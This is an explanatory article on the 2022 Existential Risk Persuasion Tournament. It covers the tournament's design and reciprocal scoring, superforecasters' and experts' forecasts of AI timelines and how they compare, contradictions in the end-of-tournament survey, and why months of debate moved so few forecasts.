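# AI timeline forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and how they resolved

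## What was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of disasters that could end or cripple humanity, and how quickly technologies that might cause them, including AI, would advance. They expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined four measures of AI ability whose outcomes were known by 2025. The generalists known as superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists had given them 24.6%. Participants also forecast when far more capable systems would arrive (the median superforecaster said 2060), but most of those forecasts can't be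 scored yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament, and the call for participants went out that spring in the name of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team. Earlier forecasting tournaments had mostly asked about things like elections and economic output, where the organisers could soon check who was right. In their plan for the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that the questions most important to human survival may take decades to answer, while those that resolve quickly may have little to do with survival. They wanted a tournament with both kinds. FRI hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts, and whether people who did well on the short-term questions tended to share a view on the long-term ones.

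### Who took part

The tournament's superforecasters were people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics and economics, in contests run by the Good Judgment Project, an earlier Tetlock research programme. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a write-up produced jointly with FRI, Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that this skill carries over to technical fields such as AI, or to forecasts decades out.

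FRI recruited experts by writing to organisations that study existential risk, university departments and research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

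The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and its companion posts of 2023 reverse the two numbers. FRI's full report on the tournament breaks the experts down by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, for a total of 80. An FRI table of AI-risk forecasts also includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so more than 80 must have taken part.

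The experts were not typical of their professions, and FRI did not claim they were. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in risks from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out of the tournament (51% did, compared with 19% of the superforecasters).

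### Four stages of forecasting

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into separate online teams of superforecasters and experts to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Participants gave their final forecasts in the last stage.

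Each team also wrote a rationale for each question, summarizing its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. On the date of advanced AI, one team wrote that a few members expected it within a decade because of the latest models, while others pointed to some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had underestimated the difficulties. FRI gave prizes for good rationales. It wanted arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, not ones that were merely persuasive. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither group persuaded the other much.

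The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The participants knew about recent advances in AI, and their rationales mention the language model GPT-3, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Gato, a DeepMind system that handled many different tasks. But the participants made their forecasts before a chatbot had made the technology familiar to the public. FRI sent out an unpaid end-of-tournament survey between November 2022 and February 2023, so some respondents had seen ChatGPT and others may not have.

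### How a group's forecast comes out of individual answers

For questions about whether something would happen, participants gave a separate probability for each of several years, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100. For questions about a date or a quantity, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. If a forecaster's 5th percentile for the arrival of some machine is 2030, she thinks there is a 5% chance that it will arrive by then. Her 50th percentile is the year by which she thinks the chance is 50%, and her 95th is the year by which she thinks it is 95%.

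FRI reports the group median, which is the middle answer when the individual answers stand in order of size. For percentile questions it takes the middle answer at each percentile separately. Here is an invented group of five, with three of the five percentiles:

| Forecaster | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2035 | 2060 |
| B | 2030 | 2041 | 2120 |
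| C | 2029 | 2050 | 2095 |
| D | 2040 | 2070 | 2110 |
| E | 2035 | 2200 | 2500 |
| Group median | 2030 | 2050 | 2110 |

The average of the five middle dates would be 2079, because E's late date raises it. The median is 2050, and would still be 2050 if E had written 3000. Each figure in the bottom row comes from a different person (B, then C, then D), so the group forecast is one that no member made. The gap between 2030 and 2110 reflects how unsure a typical member is about the date, and depends little on how far the five people disagree.

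Some of the groups behind the AI results were tiny. Of the 32 AI experts, nine gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. With five answers, the median is one person's answer. Hadshar therefore also gives medians for all the experts in the tournament, which cover more people but include those who work on climate or nuclear weapons.

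### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Accurate forecasts about 2024 are easy to reward because the organisers can score them once the year is over. They can use a standard rule such as the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she says 100% instead, her expected score rises to 0.20.

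None of this helps with a question about 2050 or 2100, when the participants may be dead and the prize money gone. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that forecasters be paid for predicting each other's forecasts instead. The organisers recruit people with strong records, split them into two independent groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organisers can calculate that median as soon as everyone has submitted. In the version the paper recommends for real use, the prize is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between a forecaster's prediction and the other group's median, so someone who misses by 20 years gets a sixteenth of the prize for missing by five.

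According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, this should lead teams towards the truth because, if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose. Karger, Monrad and colleagues work through a toy example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win money only if all three answers match. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, they are paid as much as if they all say 500 million, and none of them gains by switching alone, so everyone giving the lazy answer is a stable outcome.

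It stops being stable if we also assume that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the game always does the research, and that everybody expects careful research to lead to the same answer. A lazy forecast can then no longer match the diligent one, and the only way to win is to do the research.

The paper also warns that a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't would be tempted to leave it out of their forecast, since the other team cannot have used it. Large teams that share information reduce this temptation. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To discourage laziness, the paper suggests making everyone contribute visibly to their team's discussion.

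A harder objection is that the method rewards forecasters for predicting other people's opinions, which can be wrong. If a forecaster thinks the others are biased, she scores best by copying their bias. Karger and colleagues reply that she has little reason to expect bias in a group chosen for its accuracy. They also ran a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under a standard scoring rule, and both groups did better than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues concede that predicting opinions about outcomes "does not feel as solid as predicting actual outcomes". They propose to treat the method as an imperfect substitute, and to trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict outcomes that can be checked.

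That is a fair answer for questions that resolve soon. It is weaker for questions about AI in 2060, and the 2022 plan describes the two kinds of score as highly correlated "at least in the short run". The toy case needs everyone to believe that careful people will converge, but the two groups in the tournament did not converge on AI after months of trying. The plan softened the problem by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, a prediction of what others would say. This leaves a forecaster free to state an unpopular date. However, the money for a long-range question then rewards knowing one's colleagues, and rewards a good date only to the extent that thinking hard about others' forecasts improves one's own.

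According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money went to reciprocal scoring, persuasive arguments, and correct forecasts of intermediate steps, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, rather than to predictions of extinction itself.

### The questions about AI

The participants debated 59 questions across all fields. FRI now counts 172, apparently treating each target year as a separate question, and 38 of those had resolved by its 2025 accuracy report. The AI questions fall into the types below, where compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system and a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems developers use to compare their systems.

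| Type | What participants had to forecast | When it resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and cost | Compute used in the largest AI experiment, and the money spent on it; gains in the efficiency of algorithms | 2024 first, then 2030 |
| Benchmarks | Best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | Resolved by 2025 |
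| Milestone dates | Year in which an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Resolved in July 2025 |
| Milestone dates | Year of the first advanced AI: one system that passes four set tests, among them a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Whenever such a system appears |
| Milestone dates | Whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Economic effects | US spending on computer research and development, labour force participation in rich countries, the share of software and information services in US output | 2030 |
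| Economic effects | Whether world output in any year exceeds its earlier peak by more than 15% | 2100 |

The short-range questions in the table let FRI score forecasters, and they can also serve as early signs of how the long-range questions may resolve. Under the 2022 plan, each sign should ideally be closely tied to the distant outcome and overlap as little as possible with the others, so that each adds information. How well benchmark scores meet that standard is debatable, since a system can do well on an exam and still fail at ordinary work.

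The compute questions are more directly linked to the long-range dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that several of them match inputs to a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when transformative AI (AI with an effect as profound as the Industrial Revolution) might become affordable to train. Entering the participants' answers on spending and efficiency into that model gives a date. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* makes a similar comparison with a model from the research group Epoch, using the forecasts for 2024 and 2030. The tournament's AI dates therefore include some that participants gave directly and others derived from their forecasts about chips and budgets, which they may not have endorsed.

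## When did the forecasters expect advanced AI, and how far apart were the two groups?

The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, and the median expert expected it in 2046. That 14-year gap is modest given how unsure both groups were of their dates. The gap varied by question. The AI domain experts' probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030 was nine times the superforecasters', but the two groups came fairly close to agreeing about 2100. In FRI's survey of participants after the tournament, both groups gave much lower probabilities, and some of their answers contradicted each other.

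### The date of advanced AI

FRI asked for the year in which someone would first train, test and make public a single AI system able to do all of the following:

1. reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
2. answer questions across diverse fields of expertise with high competency;
3. show high competency on the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark;
4. learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a classic Atari game, in the equivalent of at most 100 hours of real-time play.

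In an adversarial Turing test, judges talk to a machine and a human without knowing which is which, and try hard to identify the machine. APPS is a collection of programming problems with three levels of difficulty, and interview level is the middle one. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a platform game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, which makes it hard for programs that learn by trial and error from the score.

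A single system has to have all four abilities, and someone has to check that it does. In the rationales that Hadshar collected, one team wrote that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these abilities. They might first appear together as by-products of a more capable system, whose developers might not care much about proving that it could play an old Atari game. Another team noted that researchers might pick a different game. A forecaster could therefore give a late date while expecting the underlying abilities much earlier.

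| Group | Forecasters | 5th percentile | Median date | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI domain experts | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

(The number of forecasters varies because some people left a percentile blank.)

Each group's median date falls well inside the other group's 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The superforecasters' interval is 85 years wide, about six times the gap between the medians. The groups differ most clearly at the early end, where an arrival of advanced AI between 2029 and 2034 would fall within the experts' interval but before the superforecasters' interval begins.

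The late end of the forecasts partly reflects expectations about human extinction, not just about AI. One team's high-end forecast was that nobody would ever build such a system, because the team put the chance of human extinction at distant dates above 5%. A forecaster who reasons this way has to give "never" as the 95th percentile, however easy she thinks the four tests are.

Neither group's date was early by the standards of the time. On 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasts closed, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2028 for what the site called weak AGI and 2040 for a stronger version. Both Metaculus questions also describe a single system that passes a list of tests. The weak version has an easier Turing test, of the kind that would win the silver prize in a chatbot competition, and the strong version adds general robotic abilities. Hadshar judges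 the tournament's criteria harder to meet than those of the weak version and easier than those of the strong one.

Participants who shared the outlook of Metaculus users should therefore have chosen a date between 2028 and 2040. The experts' median was six years after that range, and the superforecasters' was 20 years after it. At least one team noticed the mismatch. It reasoned that the tournament's milestone should come before the strong Metaculus one, but thought Metaculus users had probably underestimated how hard it is for one system to master several different tasks.

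### Whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists

FRI also asked for the probability that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known books on the dangers of AI. Relying on his judgement avoids the problem of a criterion, such as playing an Atari game, that nobody bothers to test. But forecasters had to guess what would convince him, and one team listed convincing Bostrom as a possible obstacle, along with slow scientific progress. He would be 127 in 2100, so people who gave high probabilities for that year were presumably treating him as a stand-in for informed opinion.

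| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The AI domain experts' probability is nine times the superforecasters' for 2030, a little over twice theirs for 2050, and about 1.2 times theirs for 2100. In percentage points, the gap is widest in 2050, at 25.5 points, and about half that in 2100. It is only eight points in 2030, but there is little room for a bigger gap when one of the numbers is 1%. So the groups disagreed mainly about whether AGI would come in the first half of the century. For 2100, the superforecasters gave a 25% chance that Bostrom would still not have affirmed that AGI had arrived, and the AI domain experts gave 13%.

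We can roughly estimate when each group's probability reaches 50% by drawing a straight line between its figures for 2050 and 2100. This gives about 2077 for the superforecasters, 2056 for all experts, and 2055 for the AI domain experts. Measured this way, the groups are over 20 years apart instead of 14. The straight line is an arbitrary choice, and if the probability rises faster in the 2050s and 2060s than later on, all three dates would be earlier.

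The line also puts Bostrom's affirmation later than advanced AI for every group, by about 17 years for the superforecasters and nine or ten for the experts. Hadshar likewise concludes that the superforecasters considered advanced AI the lower bar, if their forecasts are taken at face value. That seems reasonable given the four tests, because a machine could hold a conversation, answer exam questions, write code and play an Atari game, and still fall well short of what a philosopher would call general intelligence.

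Individual forecasts differed far more than the group medians did. One team's rationale includes an argument for a 55% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and a 100% chance by both 2050 and 2100. The 100% forecasts leave no chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI preventing this, even though that is the most likely obstacle according to the same argument. Another team's rationale includes an argument for a chance close to 0% by 2030, between 15% and 40% by 2050, and around 70% by 2100.

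### The end-of-tournament survey

FRI's unpaid survey got answers from many more people than the tournament's AI questions did. Most of its AI questions have answers from 78 superforecasters and 58 or 59 experts, 23 of them AI domain experts. They answered individually, without discussing the questions in a team.

The survey had two questions about 2070, one on AGI and one on TAI. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would, "in economic terms or otherwise". It defined TAI purely by economic growth, requiring a year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, is more than 15% above that of any earlier full year. A rebound from a slump therefore doesn't count.

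That is a very high threshold. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the pace of recent decades, and in five years at 15%. The growth test doesn't refer to AI, so taken literally, growth from any cause would meet it.

FRI also asked in the tournament whether growth would pass this 15% mark by 2100, and repeated the question in the survey. The table gives the medians, with the number of respondents in brackets. The last column covers only participants who also responded to the survey.

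| Group | AGI by 2070, survey | TAI by 2070, survey | Growth above 15% by 2100, survey | Growth above 15% by 2100, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% (78) | 3.8% (78) | 3% (78) | 2.75% (34) |
| All experts | 25% (59) | 16% (58) | 10% (58) | 16.9% (10) |
| AI domain experts | 20% (23) | 15% (23) | 5% (23) | 25% (5) |

The survey forecasts were much lower than the tournament forecasts, even though they allowed 20 more years for AGI to arrive. In the tournament, the AI domain experts gave a 46% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. In the survey, the domain experts gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2070, and the superforecasters gave 13%.

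The definitions explain at least some of the drop. Bostrom might say that AGI exists once a machine can do most intellectual work, long before machines are cheap enough to replace every plumber and nurse. ChatGPT probably doesn't explain the drop, since anyone impressed by it would likely have raised their probability.

The survey and the tournament question were also answered by different sets of people. Hadshar compares the survey with the tournament forecasts of people who took part in both, which removes tournament forecasters who did not take the survey. Removing them barely changes the superforecasters' probability for Bostrom by 2050, which goes from 20.5% to 21%. But the comparison still includes many survey respondents who had never answered the Bostrom question, since at most 31 of the 78 superforecasters had done so. If the people who chose to work on AI questions tended to expect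 AGI sooner, some of the drop comes from adding everyone else.

The groups also disagreed about what AGI would do to the economy. If only AGI could produce growth above 15%, then dividing the TAI figure by the AGI figure gives a rough probability that AGI arriving by 2070 would produce such growth by that year. This probability is 29% for the superforecasters, 64% for all experts and 75% for the AI domain experts. These are ratios of group medians, so they may not match any individual's view. Still, it seems that many superforecasters thought machines could replace human labour without such rapid economic growth, and that the experts found this less plausible.

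### Answers that contradict each other

The probability of a year of 15% growth before 2100 must be at least as high as the probability of one before 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one. In the survey, however, all three groups gave 2100 a lower probability. The superforecasters gave 3.75% for 2070 (which the table rounds to 3.8%) and 3% for 2100. The experts as a whole gave 16% and 10%, and the AI domain experts gave 15% and 5%.

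The number of respondents is the same for both questions in every group, so the same people very probably answered both. If so, some of them must have given a lower answer for 2100 than for 2070. If everyone's 2100 answer were at least as high as their 2070 answer, the 2100 median would be at least as high as the 2070 median.

The median of the 23 AI domain experts' answers is the 12th in order of size, so at least 12 experts gave 15% or more for 2070 and at least 12 gave 5% or less for 2100. With only 23 experts, at least one must have given both answers, and many more may have.

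The lack of payment in the survey is another possible explanation. FRI asked the growth question in both the tournament and the survey, so the answers can be compared. The superforecasters gave 2.75% in the tournament, where they had prize money and teammates, and 3% in the survey, where they had neither. Payment seems to have made no difference to them, although reciprocal scoring is a weaker incentive than a prize for being right. The experts' answers changed a lot, but so few experts answered in the tournament that differences in who took part could explain the whole change.

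The remaining explanations are wording and carelessness, which probably worked together. FRI asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 but asked about 2100 in terms of world output. Forecasters who already had a number in mind for transformative AI could have written it down without taking in the definition, then thought about economic growth from scratch for the other question. Experts who worked on existential risk would have been especially likely to have such a number ready, and the experts' answers clashed most. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the pattern better than the others.

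The superforecasters' slip is much smaller, at 0.75 percentage points. With 78 respondents, the median is halfway between the 39th and 40th answers, so one or two people could account for the difference. In effect, the group answered "about 3%" for both 2070 and 2100. Even that is odd, because it implies that such growth, if it comes this century, will almost certainly come by 2070. It is hard to see why a group that expected advanced AI in 2060 would think so.

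The survey answers about AGI also conflict. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI will arise within the next 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. If everyone answered both questions, at least nine or ten superforecasters and about 15 experts agreed that AGI will arise by the end of 2072 but gave it less than a 50% chance of arising by 2070.

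The agreement scale, which has no numbers on it, seems the most likely explanation for this. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in time, and considers that high, might tick "agree". Some respondents may also have reverted to a looser idea of AGI than the one FRI had defined. The two extra years can't account for the difference, because one superforecaster in eight and one expert in four would have needed their probability of AGI to pass 50% in 2071 or 2072. The lack of payment can't account for it either, since both answers come from the same unpaid survey.

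These problems affect some figures much more than others. The superforecasters gave almost the same low estimate for explosive growth three times, so it probably reflects what they thought. The AI domain experts' estimates for the same event by the same year range from 5% to 25%, so using either number alone to represent them would be misleading.

### What a handful of experts can establish

Some people who knew the field held these views, but groups of nine and five AI domain experts are too small to show how common the views were.

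If 30% of AI specialists expected AGI early and 70% expected it late, a random group of five would have a 16% chance of including at least three from the early minority, which would make the group's median early too. With nine people, the chance would still be about 10%. FRI's five experts were also not a random sample, since they had applied to a tournament about existential risk, stayed in it, and answered a question about AGI that most of the other AI experts left unanswered.

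The growth question suggests how much this can matter. In the tournament, the five AI domain experts put the chance of 15% growth by 2100 at 25%, nine times the superforecasters' figure. In the survey, 23 AI domain experts put it at 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The simplest explanation is that the original five expected much more from AI than the other 18 did, though some of the five may have changed their minds or answered the survey in a hurry.

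The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the Bostrom question, which has its first deadline in 2030, among the questions to watch that year. The superforecasters gave it 1% and the domain experts 9%. The 9% is one person's forecast, and a different volunteer could have given 3% or 20%.

The full group of experts is only somewhat larger, and it includes the AI domain experts. They make up nine of the 23 or 24 experts who dated advanced AI, and five of the 12 to 15 who answered the question about Bostrom. Where the two groups' medians agree, as they do on 2046, it is partly because the groups share members. The other experts' answers show what people worried about catastrophe thought about AI, but they can't replace answers from the missing AI researchers.

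The direction of the disagreement is better supported than its size. On every question in this section's tables, the superforecasters gave a later median date or a lower probability than either set of experts. The survey, which included 23 AI domain experts, has the same ordering. But its AI domain experts put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 20%, slightly below the 25% for all experts, so it doesn't support the idea that people who knew more about AI expected it sooner.

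Hadshar cites three earlier, larger surveys of machine-learning researchers in which the median date for human-level machine intelligence fell between 2060 and 2068, well after 2046. That milestone requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so it should come later than advanced AI, and a researcher could consistently believe in both dates. The tournament's nine AI experts may have been typical of their profession or unusually bold, and we can't tell which from their forecasts alone.

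## Why did four months of argument move so few forecasts?

The superforecasters and experts had months to change each other's minds, and mostly failed. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament, and Hadshar notes that the two groups disagreed most on the AI questions. Judging by the teams' rationales, one reason they didn't converge may be that both sides largely accepted the same facts about recent AI but disagreed about which period of history to extrapolate from. Nothing that happened during the tournament could settle that disagreement.

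### The case for earlier dates

People who expected advanced AI early usually pointed to recent progress. One team listed gains over the previous five years in vision, speech, language, image generation, planning and robotics, along with products for uses such as medical diagnosis and credit scoring. Members who forecast later dates didn't dispute the list, but gave more weight to the field's decades of unmet expectations.

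Scaling laws gave a reason to expect the progress to continue. They describe how a model's errors fall predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). One team noted growing support for the view that scaling alone would produce AGI, without further theoretical breakthroughs. The same team countered that earlier machine learning methods had also brought rapid gains before reaching their limits, and that growth which eventually levels off looks exponential at first. A trend line through the early years can't show when growth will start to level off.

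Most members of another team expected obstacles that more data and computing power could not overcome, but conceded that they might be drastically underestimating near-term progress. Bostrom could affirm AGI this century even if researchers had not overcome every obstacle.

AI had also been progressing faster than predicted. According to one rationale, researchers had often named tasks that seemed impossible and then achieved them within a decade or two, so a system might pass all four tests for advanced AI as early as the late 2020s. Sceptics replied that the surprises had come in narrow fields and were weak evidence of general ability.

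Some of the evidence for shortening timelines was weaker than it looked. One team cited a survey of researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the median wait for human-level machine intelligence had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 37 years in 2022. The team described this as a timeline eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed by 2022, so the predicted date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

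The same team suggested deferring to the people who had studied the question longest, such as Cotra and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and to the Metaculus community because of its good record. Others answered that specialists tend to be optimistic about how fast their field will move, and one team cited Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as an example. Deference also supported early dates less than its advocates implied. One team praised the forecasts of Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who gave roughly a 50% chance by 2060, though for a different milestone. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was also 2060, so copying him would hardly have moved them.

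### The case for later dates

Several teams doubted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would ever lead to AGI. One team called current research a dead end. Another expected the field to need at least one paradigm shift, and probably a few, and added that scientific breakthroughs are extremely hard to predict. But if nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, it might come in 2030, so this is a better argument for being unsure than for choosing a late date.

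Forecasters had a more specific reason to expect delay, because one system had to pass all four tests. One team expected AI to manage the exam questions and programming problems fairly soon, but thought meeting all the criteria together would be much harder. Some members of another team suspected that a model that excelled in one field and generalised to others might need more data and computing power than the world would have. Another objection was that most human behaviour leaves no digital record to train on. The adversarial Turing test would presumably expose such gaps, because the judges can ask about anything.

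One team countered by citing Gato as evidence that a single system could combine diverse abilities, though Gato didn't show how soon a system would do every task well.

Requiring all four abilities should delay the date more if they arrive independently than if they arrive together. Suppose a forecaster gives each ability an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. If they are independent, the chance of having all four by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a single advance in general intelligence would bring all of them, the chance is close to 80%. So two forecasters can agree on the probability of each ability and still differ by nearly a factor of two on the probability of the milestone.

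Another common argument for late dates was that past forecasts had been too optimistic. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had a record of "extreme optimism" and that readers should be skeptical of their predictions. This can be true even if AI had been arriving ahead of schedule, because people had for decades predicted AGI too early, while recent forecasts about narrow tasks had often been too late. Forecasters had to decide which record was the better guide to when a system with four fairly broad abilities would arrive.

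The remaining arguments were about the world outside AI labs. War might halt research, although the team that raised this said it might also start an arms race. Public fear might lead to restrictive laws. One team expected governments, protesters and criminals to attack AI systems, for example by poisoning their training data. Some forecasters doubted that spending on computing could keep growing at its recent pace. One team relayed Bostrom's idea that we may be living in a simulation, whose operators might not let us build AGI. On the other side, several teams thought quantum computing might speed up AI progress.

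### How far the forecasts moved

The failure of persuasion that Karger and colleagues reported was about forecasts of risk. For the two AI milestones, Hadshar reports how the standard deviation of each group's forecasts changed, rather than the median. The standard deviation measures how far individual forecasts typically lie from the group's average.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
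|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | down 38% | up 35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | down 42% | up 207% |

A group can draw together without getting any closer to its opponents, so the middle column alone doesn't show that debate was working. For example, five superforecasters might date advanced AI to 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2080, then move to 2048, 2054, 2060, 2066 and 2072 after discussion. Their standard deviation would fall from 14.1 years to 8.5, or by 40%, but their median would still be 2060. If the experts' median stayed at 2046, the groups would be 14 years apart both before and after. If each superforecaster's new date were ten years later still, the standard deviation would fall by the same 40%, but the gap would grow to 24 years.

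One forecaster can cause a fall of that size. Suppose 32 forecasters give dates that average 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and a 33rd says 2300. The standard deviation for all 33 is about 46 years. If the 33rd forecaster changes their date to 2180 and nobody else changes theirs, it drops to 28 years, a fall of about 38%. The similar fall on the Bostrom question makes it more likely that the superforecasters' dates really converged, although many of the same people probably answered both questions.

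The experts' figures are weaker still, especially on the Bostrom question, where only five gave final forecasts. If five people begin with 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52%, and the last changes to 75%, the group's standard deviation rises from 4 points to 12.5, an increase of 212%, while the median remains 46%. Dropouts could have a similar effect if different people answered at the start and the end. Reviewers for the Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, wanted more statistical inference in the tournament report, and percentages like these illustrate the need for it.

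### Explanations for the failure

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were methodically weighing evidence and revising their probabilities to match. On this explanation, participants felt freer to seek confirmation when no result would soon embarrass them. Two findings fit this explanation. Participants who were especially worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

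The pattern in their own forecasts also has an innocent explanation, since someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2050 should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's views is harder to explain innocently. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, described a similar mistake in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, that he had largely forgotten that intelligent people could consider the recent advances mostly hype. He entered the tournament unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

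This helps to explain why the worried participants persuaded so few people, but not why they were unmoved themselves, or why the superforecasters were.

Forecasters who start far apart can remain far apart even if they weigh evidence perfectly. Suppose a superforecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 20% chance and an expert gives it 46%, roughly the group medians on the Bostrom question. They both learn something that is twice as likely to be true if AGI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't. Bayes' rule doubles each person's odds, so the superforecaster moves to 33% and the expert to 63%, which widens the gap from 26 points to 30. Evidence that was 100 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't would bring them to 96% and 99%, but nothing that decisive turned up during the tournament.

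According to McCluskey, some sceptics started with low forecasts because they remembered other technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts had predicted. They presumed that the people predicting the largest effects from AI were wrong too.

This explains how a gap can persist, but not why good arguments would have so little effect on anyone. The participants must have already known the arguments or thought them weak. Both are plausible because many of the arguments in the rationales had been public for years.

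Astral Codex Ten largely rejected the idea that superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk because nobody could collect a prize after extinction. The difference between a 0.4% risk and a 3% risk seemed too small to make distorting a forecast for money worthwhile, and survival until 2100 would provide little evidence about which estimate was right.

That defence works less well for dates, since 2046 and 2060 are quite different answers. A forecaster could also earn money by correctly predicting that the other side wouldn't budge, without reconsidering her own date. So the rewards did little to encourage a change of mind, though they didn't penalise one. Better prizes probably wouldn't have changed much, since the superforecasters' answers on explosive growth were nearly the same with and without pay.

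Dropouts and thin engagement may help explain why so few forecasts moved. Based on the dropout rates, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained at the end. The Bostrom question had only five AI domain experts, and Hadshar quotes rationales on it from seven teams, so some of those teams probably had no AI domain expert to argue with. The experts who stayed may also have been the most committed to their views.

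The participants who remained had many questions to work through. McCluskey recalls that the organisers assigned each person at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to work on more. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points that drove the disagreement, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that people could discuss such complicated topics well in written comment threads, and wished he could have set up calls to examine their assumptions. A third participant recalled that the two groups met only after months of work, when people were low on energy and posting in the forum was optional.

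McCluskey's one clear success shows how slow it was to change someone's mind. He met someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality, and pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect. The other person came to think the problem might be solvable, but McCluskey suspected this person had several similar objections that they never discussed. With a handful of objections per person and dozens of questions to cover, even willing participants would have run out of time.

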